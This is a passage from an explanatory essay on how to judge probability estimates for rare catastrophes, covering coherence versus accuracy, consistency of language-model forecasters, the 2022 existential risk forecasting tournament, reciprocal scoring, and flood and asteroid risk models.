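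The nearest consistent set of probabilities can be implausible. If someone gives a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next fifty years and 5% in the next hundred, the nearest consistent set is 7.5% for both, which leaves no chance that the first nuclear war comes in the second fifty years. The nearest set also depends on the scoring rule. For Nora, the logarithmic score gives about 1.3%, 1.9% and 3.2%.

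*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which an incoherent set of estimates has exactly one nearest coherent set. Predd and colleagues had assumed that the total score is a sum of separate scores, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that their result holds under much weaker conditions. These papers strengthen the argument that estimates should be coherent, but they don't show that coherence improves accuracy by any larger amount.

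### An alarmist and a denier

The second half of the theorem is that if a set of estimates is coherent, no other set is guaranteed to score at least as well. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one coherent person's estimates of the risk of nuclear war to another's, however much they disagree.

| Next fifty years | Alarmist | Denier | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| War by accident | 10% | 0.004% | 2% |
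| War on purpose | 20% | 0.006% | 3% |
| Either | 30% | 0.01% | 2% |
| No nuclear war | 70% | 99.99% | 98% |

The alarmist and the denier both pass every coherence check, even though the alarmist gives nuclear war 3,000 times the probability the denier does. The denier will have the better accuracy score unless there is a war. If a lecture persuaded the denier to adopt the alarmist's probabilities, the results of the coherence checks would not change.

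Nora is the only one who fails the consistency test, but she may be the most accurate. Suppose the true chances are 2%, 3% and 5%. The expected penalty for her three answers about war is then 0.0009 higher than for the true chances. The denier's is about 0.0038 higher and the alarmist's about 0.098 higher. Nora's one mistake about how her estimates fit together adds much less to the penalty than the others' mistakes about the danger itself.

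### Do coherent people know more?

The early experiments found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. George Wright, Peter Ayton and others compared the two in several studies between 1987 and 1994, and the last of these concluded that differences in coherence might not predict accuracy.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue that that conclusion was premature because the experiments were too small to detect a moderate correlation and scored accuracy and coherence differently. The accuracy score added up squared errors, whereas the coherence score averaged errors that could cancel out. Someone whose answers added up to 120% on one topic and 80% on another would have an average error of zero and look perfectly coherent. This serious flaw makes the null results uninformative, but it doesn't show that there is a link.

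Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, approached the question from the other side. They began with superforecasters, whose accuracy was already known, and tested whether they were also more coherent than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. One survey, with 343 participants, included five problems that require Bayes's theorem. In one of them, 1% of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80% of cancers, and it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 8%. Mellers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within one percentage point:

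| Problem | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |

Superforecasters did significantly better on all five problems, but those who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as everyone else who got it wrong. More of them knew the rule, but they don't seem to have been better at estimating the answer without it.

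Mellers and colleagues also measured how precisely people interpreted phrases such as "likely" and how far apart they placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible". These skills and coherence correlated with one another at between .08 and .39. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at .46 in one survey and .60 in the other. Based on these results, the team suggested that good judgment may be closer to a single ability than psychologists had supposed.

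The evidence for a link between coherence and accuracy is weaker than the combined score suggests, because that score also includes the two tasks about phrases. The groups also differed in many other ways. Superforecasters worked in teams and were more intelligent than the average forecaster, while the ordinary forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability. Intelligence alone could make people better at textbook problems and at predicting elections. If so, teaching them to solve the textbook problems wouldn't improve their election predictions.

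### Giving coherent people more weight

If coherence is a sign of accuracy, a group's average should improve when its more coherent members are given more weight. Collins and colleagues tested this by reanalysing two earlier datasets.

In the first study, 58 students gave four probabilities for each of 60 general-knowledge topics: that one statement was true (Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon), that it was false, that a rival statement was true (Buzz Aldrin was the first), and that one or the other was true. In the second, 2,858 people answered questions about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. They received some of the probabilities linking the species to their genes and had to work out the rest, which could be calculated with Bayes's theorem.

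Collins and colleagues moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent set and recorded how far they had to move, a distance they call *ι* (iota). One of their formulas for a person's weight is

$$\omega=e^{-\beta\iota}$$

where a larger *β* penalises incoherence more heavily. Compared with an ordinary average, weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% in general knowledge and up to 38.0% on the turtle problems. These are the best results from a large number of combinations of formulas, settings and group sizes, so someone who had to choose a method in advance should expect less. But weighting helped in most of the combinations, and the gain was on top of any improvement from making each person's answers coherent.

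Collins and colleagues propose two ways coherence could be linked to accuracy. On the causal route, applying the rules produces the right answer, as it did for the turtles. On the diagnostic route, coherence is a by-product of knowledge. Someone who is certain that Armstrong was first on the moon will give 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for "either", and these answers are coherent even if she has never heard of the addition rule.

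Coherence can be a misleading sign of accuracy. Someone who is sure that Aldrin was the first person on the moon is wrong but perfectly coherent. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to every question, which was also coherent but badly wrong. The heaviest weighting favored such answers, and a larger group was more likely to include one of the four, so increasing the group from 25 people to 100 made the average slightly worse in one condition.

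Coherence also transferred poorly between tasks. When Collins and colleagues weighted a student's answer by her coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved slightly if the related questions were far apart and hardly at all if they were together. The weighting worked better for the turtles, where the same theorem applied throughout. A person's coherence about elections or astronauts is therefore weak evidence of how much to trust her about pandemics.

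Both routes are harder to use for catastrophes. Nobody knows whether there will be a nuclear war the way an expert knows who first walked on the moon, and people who answer 0% to everything are the most likely to be both certain and coherent. The causal route can still work, but only if the person starts with the right inputs. The turtle researchers supplied those inputs, but nobody can supply them for human extinction.

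The weighting formula also favours low estimates. Imagine three people who make the same mistake as Nora at different levels. With *β* at 10, a middle value in the reanalysis, they would receive these weights:

| Answers for the two causes and "either" | Weight | Corrected "either" |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 20% | 0.18 | 30% |
| 2%, 3%, 2% | 0.84 | 3% |
| 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.3% |

All three people are equally inconsistent in relative terms, but the estimates of someone who gives only tiny numbers can't move far in absolute terms. An ordinary average of the three corrected estimates is 11.1%, while the weighted average is 4.1%. An organisation that used this method for extinction risk would lower its estimate without learning anything about extinction. Measuring inconsistency with ratios instead of absolute differences would avoid this problem.

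### Consistency in language models

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, which few people would be willing to do. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models that were available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions, built from forecasting sites and news articles. The underlying questions had resolved within a few months, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores.

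Models that gave more consistent answers also forecast more accurately. For some consistency checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, while other checks showed little correlation. The highest correlations far exceed any in the studies of people, but they come from comparing a few models of very different ability. Stronger models may be better at both consistency and accuracy, as superforecasters may be.

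Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a single forecasting model more consistent. For each question, their program generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts for all of them, and adjusted the forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that removing incoherence improves the total score over all the related questions. The score on the original question may not improve, and the total gain can be too small to notice. This half of the study is the more relevant one for judging a lecture, because a lecturer also tries to improve a given forecaster.

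The team has published another 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. The outcomes will show whether consistency also predicts accuracy for forecasts made several years ahead.

### Is incoherence harmful?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, reject coherence as a general standard of rationality. For example, someone who believes there is a 99% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent but wrong. They cite an estimate that a similar belief held by the South African government led to some 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but would have approved HIV treatment.

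The squared errors support this argument. Since HIV does cause AIDS, the two answers that deny it have a total squared error of 1.96. Moving the incoherent person's answers to the nearest coherent pair would reduce her total squared error by 0.00004.

Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. Economists often warn that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could lose all her money by paying a little for each exchange in an endless cycle. Arkes and colleagues found no demonstration of this happening to anyone in 107 articles on the subject. Of 1,036 articles on a related inconsistency, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, only four tested whether people lost money when others exploited it. In those four, people soon became more consistent or lost less. When Arkes and colleagues asked roughly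 1,000 researchers for further examples, they received ten suggestions and thought only one worth closer examination.

Direct evidence about beliefs comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, for several probabilities about a screening test for prostate cancer. The correlation between the consistency of a person's answers and their accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

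According to Mellers and colleagues, defenders of coherence reply that doctors, judges and other professionals make the same mistakes in familiar tasks on which they stake their reputations. This answers the complaint that incoherence appears only in artificial puzzles, but it doesn't show that the mistakes do any harm. Arkes and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test.

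Two other replies are stronger for catastrophes. Many of the examples in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* concern choices. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one when there are two, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice without being foolish. Someone who thinks an accidental nuclear war is more likely than a nuclear war of any kind has no such excuse. Arkes and colleagues also find it reassuring that people become more consistent when inconsistency costs them money. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about human extinction, so the errors can persist.

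On balance, Arkes and colleagues are right that coherence is a poor measure of how good someone's beliefs are, but it is still useful for finding errors. Nora can't defend all three of her answers. Pointing this out gives her a reason to reconsider them, though it doesn't show which one to change.

### When coherence is taught

A lecturer who knows that researchers will check for coherence can easily teach the rules. Doing so could make coherence useless as a sign of knowledge, even though it sounds like an improvement.

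Suppose that 20 people in a lecture audience of 100 know a lot about nuclear risk and 80 know little. Before the lecture, the knowledgeable people are much more likely to give coherent answers. The lecturer then explains that the probabilities of the parts must add up to the probability of the whole, and that the total risk can't fall as the period gets longer.

| | Coherent before | Coherent after |
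|---|---|---|
| 20 people who know the subject | 18 | 19 |
| 80 people who don't | 20 | 72 |
| Share of the coherent people who know the subject | 47% | 21% |

Before the lecture, 38% of the audience was coherent, and picking a coherent person more than doubled the chance of finding a knowledgeable one. Afterwards, 91% was coherent but still only 20% was knowledgeable, so picking a coherent person hardly helped. The lecturer could report the rise in coherence even though nobody had learned anything about nuclear war.

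The numbers are invented, but Collins and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect. In the general-knowledge experiment, some students rated the four related statements one after another, while others rated a statement from every other topic before returning to the same topic. Weighting by coherence worked better for the second group. Collins and colleagues explain that people who see related questions together can notice and follow the rule without knowing the answer. When the questions are far apart, people find it hard to stay coherent unless they know the facts. If placing related questions together makes coherence a weaker sign of knowledge, teaching people the rule would presumably weaken it further.

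Training can make a language model more coherent without teaching it more about the events it judges. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked small models for probabilities in 20 subjects, such as whether a student would drop out. They then trained each model to keep its own stated probability when the stakes changed and to choose the action that followed from it, without using the true outcomes as training targets. The models became substantially more coherent, including in subjects left out of the training. A model that began with a poor estimate would have learned to act on it more consistently. Yamin and colleagues say that their measure of stable beliefs is "not calibration".

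Teaching the rules of probability can still help people who have good information but combine it badly. Someone may have sound reasons to give a 10% chance to a war between two powers and a 5% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, but then give 5% for both together because she forgets to multiply. Multiplying gives 0.5%. The same lesson would make someone less accurate if her 5% for both was right and she lowered it to fit a poor guess about the chance of war.

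Researchers who want to use coherence as a sign of knowledge should therefore measure it before the lecture, with the related questions placed far apart. To find out whether the lecture helped, they can give people the same kind of multi-step problem about events whose frequencies are known, such as house fires or floods, and check whether the answers move closer to those frequencies.

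## Can the estimates of experts and forecasters serve as the standard?

Researchers can check estimates of house fires and floods against known frequencies, but for nuclear war and human extinction they can only turn to the opinions of people who seem qualified to judge. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such opinions from two well-qualified groups, which gave very different answers.

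### The tournament and its two answers

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run dangers generally. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. Experts and superforecasters debated each other only in the later stages. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' answers. It used the second bonus in place of one for accuracy on questions about 2050 and 2100, which nobody could score in time to award a prize.

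The plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to the same good answers. These were their median estimates at the end:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
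| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. About 30 AI specialists provided the expert figures for AI. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

The individual estimates behind the medians varied enormously. The AI specialists' estimates of extinction from AI were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, with a couple of much lower answers. Among all participants, estimates ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%, leaving out the few answers of zero and the most extreme 5% at each end.

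The confidence intervals can make forecasters seem to agree more than they do. One commenter on the institute's announcement was struck that the upper end of the superforecasters' interval for total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. Another pointed out that the interval is for the group's median, so it can be narrow even when individuals disagree widely.

### One change, two verdicts

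Suppose a lecture leads Omar to raise his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.5% to 3%. If the experts' estimate is the standard, the lecture fully corrected an estimate that was six times too low, but if the superforecasters' estimate is the standard, it turned a slightly high estimate into one that is almost eight times too high.

We can calculate where the verdict changes. Suppose the benchmark *b* were the true probability. By the Brier score, Omar's new estimate would be better if *b* is above the midpoint of his two answers, which is 1.75%. By the logarithmic score, his old estimate *p*₀ and his new one *p*₁ tie when

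$$b\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-b)\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}=0$$

which gives *b* = 1.40%. The experts' median is well above both tie points and the superforecasters' is well below, so the choice of group settles the matter.

Pooling the groups still requires deciding how much weight each should get. The median for all participants, leaving out the zeros, was about 1%, and by that standard Omar's judgment got worse. If the institute had recruited more AI specialists and fewer superforecasters, the median would have been higher, and the same change might have been an improvement.

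The two groups agreed more about what to do than about how likely extinction is. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, reports that when participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that otherwise spent nothing on these dangers, the superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear risk than to AI by the end of the tournament. Omar's readiness to act might therefore have a clearer standard than his estimate does. If he moved a donation from another danger to AI, he would be following both groups' advice.

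### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants had carefully weighed all the evidence, including the fact that other capable people disagreed with them. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

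In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation, but people who sincerely believed that AI would be fairly safe until it became much more powerful would also forecast this way.

Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. He often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten the details. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another participant doubted that people could settle such complex questions in comment threads and would have preferred calls.

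*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether better discussion would help, using 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer, which suggests that poor discussion was not the main problem. The researchers also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might bring the groups together. They expected the best one to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

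Part of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group put the chance of a broad set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Someone who shares the sceptics' view of the coming centuries could look complacent by the concerned group's standard only because the question stops at 2100.

### Reasons to trust each group

The case for the experts is that they know more about the dangers. An AI specialist, for example, knows more about what current systems can do and which safety methods have failed. The AI experts in the tournament also predicted short-run AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

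However, people choose their fields, and someone who already thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to study that danger than someone who thinks it is a fantasy. Suppose that 900 students put the risk at 0.1% and 100 put it at 5%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second become specialists, there will be 29 specialists, 20 of whom say 5%. Their median will be 5%, fifty times the median of all 1,000 students, even before they have learned anything about the subject.

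Selection may have affected the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people may have joined the movement because they had studied the dangers and found them alarming.

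People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This makes specialist knowledge a less convincing explanation of the high estimates for AI, because knowing how AI systems work shouldn't tell anyone much about pandemics. The link might come from a general view of how fragile the world is, which could be correct but doesn't depend on expertise in AI.

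Superforecasters have a proven record and usually have less personal stake in whether any one danger is important. But they earned that record on questions that resolve within about two years, most of them about events that are not extremely rare. Their median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI is far outside the range in which anyone has tested their accuracy.

Forecasters' habit of expecting little to change could also mislead them about extinction. The habit works on most short-run questions, but it would produce a low estimate for extinction whether or not the danger was real.

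Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are a clear authority on AI. The experts deserve more weight on how fast the technology will advance, but no track record supports either group's estimate of the chance that it will kill everyone.

Both sets of estimates are also getting old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will question experts repeatedly about AI progress, but forecasts of progress can't replace estimates of extinction risk. If Omar raised his estimate because of something that happened in 2025, estimates from 2022 can't show that he was wrong to raise it.

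### Paying people to predict each other

The institute's method of rewarding long-run forecasts might offer a way to choose between the groups. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose it for questions that nobody can resolve in time, or at all. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
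2. Each forecaster studies the question, discusses it with her own team and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organisers compare her answer with the other team's actual median and pay her more the closer she was.

The forecasters get their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100, because they are scored on how well they predict another team's median. This can still reward looking for the truth, even though they are predicting other people's opinions. If a forecaster thinks that the other team is competent and careful and has the same evidence, her best guess about their median is also her best guess about the answer.

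Karger and colleagues express this in a simple model. Let *T* be the true answer, *f* the forecast she submits and *m* the average forecast of the others. She cares about the truth to a degree *a*, the prize for matching the others has a weight *r*, and her effort has a cost *C*. Her overall payoff is

$$U=-a\,(f-T)^2-r\,(f-m)^2-C$$

and the forecast that gives her the highest expected payoff is a weighted average of her best guesses about *T* and *m*:

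$$f=\frac{a\,E[T]+r\,E[m]}{a+r}$$

The model assumes that everyone's evidence is unbiased, or too high as often as it is too low. A forecaster then has no reason to expect the others' forecasts to be above or below her own best guess of the truth. That guess is therefore also her best guess of their forecasts, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize gives her a reason to work harder, because better evidence brings her closer to both the truth and the other forecasters.

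A forecaster who expects the others to be biased has an incentive to misreport her own belief. Suppose an AI specialist believes the risk of extinction is 3% but expects the other team to say 0.38%. If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.38%, or about 0.64%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with excellent records have little reason to expect bias from each other. That is reasonable for oil prices but much less so for extinction, because everyone in the tournament could see that the groups disagreed.

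The tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say. The specialist could then honestly give 3% as her own forecast and predict 0.38% for the superforecasters. But the reciprocal score depended only on her predictions about other people, so it gave her no direct reward for getting her own forecast right.

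Forecasters could also all agree on an answer that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these figures, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to do it too to win the prize.

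Private information causes a different problem. Someone who has found an important report that nobody on the other team will read would do best to ignore it. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

### What the tests of reciprocal scoring found

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers soon became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to come closest to the actual outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters most closely, and a control group knew the winners would be drawn at random.

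On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The two rewarded groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did significantly better than the control group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave around their best guesses, rewarding people for matching the outcomes worked slightly better.

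The experiment is good evidence that a prize for matching a panel can make people try as hard as a prize for being right. But the panel was the most accurate group on the main measure, so matching it usually meant getting closer to the truth. We therefore can't learn from this experiment what happens when the panel is wrong.

A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce that number. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check most of the rankings directly, though later research supported some of them, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings.

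The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters may have had the same evidence and made the same mistake, such as expecting vaccines or changes in behaviour to end the pandemic sooner. Averaging forecasts doesn't correct a shared mistake, because it only reduces errors that differ from person to person.

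Some forecasters also didn't always report exactly what they believed. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes changed their answers, by about 15% on average. That is a small change to a forecast of COVID-19 deaths, but forecasters who disagreed more might have changed their answers by more.

In the existential risk tournament, people who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of extinction. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group:

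| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Whole group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

The evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate is weak, partly because the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' overall advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may just know what their colleagues think.

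Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This mistake would lower their reciprocal scores, but they could still be right about AI. In their earlier proposal for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend treating these scores "warily, as imperfect proxies", and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict events that can be checked.

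The method is even less suitable for judging a lecture. If the lecturer tells Omar that the experts' median is 3%, Omar will predict their answer accurately without understanding AI any better. Researchers should therefore ask him separately what he thinks the experts would say and what he believes himself.

### Scoring against a range

Since there is no good reason to choose only one group, researchers could score people against every benchmark between the two groups' medians, which for extinction from AI would mean every value from 0.38% to 3%. They would call a change an improvement only if it improved scores against every benchmark, and a deterioration only if it worsened scores against every benchmark. They would leave any other change unclassified.

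If someone raises her estimate, the new estimate is better than the old one by every benchmark above the tie point and worse by every benchmark below it. If she lowers her estimate, the reverse is true.

| Change in estimate | Tie point, Brier | Tie point, logarithmic | Verdict for benchmarks from 0.38% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.05% | Better |
| 40% to 5% | 22.5% | 18.1% | Better |
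| 3% to 20% | 11.5% | 9.2% | Worse |
| 0.5% to 3% | 1.75% | 1.40% | Unclassified |
| 0.1% to 10% | 5.05% | 2.2% | Worse by Brier, unclassified by logarithmic |

The range can identify someone who moves away from near-certainty that nothing will happen, and someone who becomes much more alarmed than the typical expert. It can't classify Omar, because a well-qualified group might give either of his answers. The last change goes from one side of the range to the other, so the verdict depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes an estimate that is too low.

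Many people may start inside the range, where most modest changes can't be classified. The public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was inside the range when people answered in percentages, but far below it when they answered as "1 in X".

Researchers also have to choose how wide the range should be. A range between the two medians leaves out most of the disagreement within each group. If researchers instead used the middle 90% of individual estimates, from about 1 in a million to 37%, they couldn't classify any of the five changes in the table. A narrower range lets them classify more changes but is more likely to exclude the true probability, and even the widest range of opinions might exclude it. Researchers should fix the range before they see the results and report how many people's changes they couldn't classify.

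Experts' and forecasters' estimates can also be used to assess changes in how people rank dangers. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and, in a survey after the tournament, 0.01% for engineered pathogens. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 10%, 0.1% and 3.3% for the same dangers, though he looked as far as 2120 and included other ways in which humanity could permanently lose its potential. Both rankings put AI above nuclear war, so someone who comes to see AI as the greater threat to humanity's survival has moved towards both. But only Ord's puts engineered pathogens above nuclear war, so if someone comes to fear pathogens more, the change can't be classified as better or worse calibration.

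## Can risk models serve as the standard?

To avoid relying on anyone's opinion, a researcher can compare people's answers with a risk model, which calculates the probability of a disaster from physical laws, past events or a chain of causes. Flood models are good enough for this. But models of AI risk get many of their numbers from experts, so a researcher who uses them is still relying on opinion.

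### Floods in New York

In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015) compared the beliefs of more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City with a model of the risk to their homes. About 70% of the homeowners had suffered flood damage in Hurricane Sandy, six months before the survey.

Interviewers asked people by telephone whether their homes would flood more or less often than once in 100 years, then narrowed the range and asked for a best estimate. They also asked what repairs would cost after a flood. The researchers' model used 549 simulated storms to calculate each home's yearly chance of flooding and the likely damage.

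They counted an answer as correct if it was within 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's figure. They preferred 50%, which was within the model's own margin of error. If the model gave a home a 1% chance, any answer from 0.5% to 1.5% was then correct:

| | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Damage from a flood | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Chance multiplied by damage | 35% | 18% | 48% |

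About half the homeowners overestimated the chance of a flood, and nearly half underestimated the damage. These errors can cancel out, since someone who doubles the chance and halves the damage still gets the expected loss right.

The margins are stricter for high answers than for low ones. With the 75% margin, an answer almost four times too low counts as correct, while one twice too high counts as wrong. The conclusion about probability doesn't depend on this asymmetry. If we instead allow a factor of 1.75 in either direction, 51% of the answers are still too high and only 25% to 28% are too low.

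The most useful result is that homeowners' estimates of their chance of flooding rose only slightly with the model's. On average, homeowners expected a flood once in 72 years, fairly close to the model's average of about once in 50. But when one home was ten times as likely to flood as another with the same maximum water depth, its owner's estimate was only about 30% higher. Damage estimates responded more, roughly doubling when the model's figure was ten times as high. Whether homeowners thought a flood too unlikely to worry about was not significantly related to the model's figures. Comparing only the averages would not have shown how weakly homeowners' views tracked the model.

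The standard is uncertain even for floods. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's flood maps give one zone a 0.2% chance of flooding each year. In Botzen and colleagues' model, the average for homes in that zone was 1.57%, almost eight times as high. A homeowner there who said 1% would be correct according to the model but five times too high according to the map. Botzen and colleagues have good reasons to prefer their model, since studies have found the maps to be outdated and often wrong. But homeowners could look up the map and not the model, so the survey shows how accurate their estimates were, not how well they used the information they had.

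### Asteroids and the people who survive them

Asteroid impacts are much rarer than floods, but they follow well-understood laws of motion, and astronomers can observe many of the objects that might hit us. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews how researchers estimate the probability of asteroid impacts and other threats to civilisation. For impacts, some researchers extrapolate from past ones, and others adapt astronomical models.

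Near misses can make up for a short record. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of data has a 67% chance of containing no impact. Counting the asteroids of that size that passed close by gives a better estimate of the yearly chance.

Published figures for large impacts still differ. Berger and colleagues quoted a chance of 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million a year, while a 2003 expert estimate was about 1 in a billion. The gap may come from different definitions of "large". It hardly matters for judging many lay answers, because an answer of 1% for such an impact by 2100 is more than 6,000 times too high even by the highest of these figures.

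The chance of extinction is harder to calculate than the chance of an impact. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) wrote a reply to Beard and his co-authors, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He points out that a catastrophe has to happen and also has to be severe enough to pass some threshold. For extinction, this means

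$$P(\text{extinction by asteroid})=P(\text{impact})\times P(\text{no one survives, given an impact})$$

Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. The chance that no one would survive it depends on food stocks, the climate afterward and how well people cooperate, so it can't be worked out from the record of past impacts. If one expert puts the chance of no survivors at 1% and another puts it at 50%, their estimates of extinction risk will differ by a factor of 50, even if they agree on the chance of an impact.

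### When the argument might be wrong

Very small probabilities have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. A safety report gives us *r*, the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let *q* be the chance that the argument is flawed, and *s* the chance of a catastrophe if it is. The total chance, *p*, is then

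$$p=(1-q)\,r+q\,s$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think a catastrophe is very unlikely, and put the chance at 1 in 1,000. Then

$$p=0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 1.001\times 10^{-6}$$

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe happened, we could be about 99.9% sure that the argument had been flawed.

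The same correction has little effect on a flood estimate. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance that a home will flood, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of a flood is 10%. The overall chance is then 2.8%, which is still within the 50% margin.

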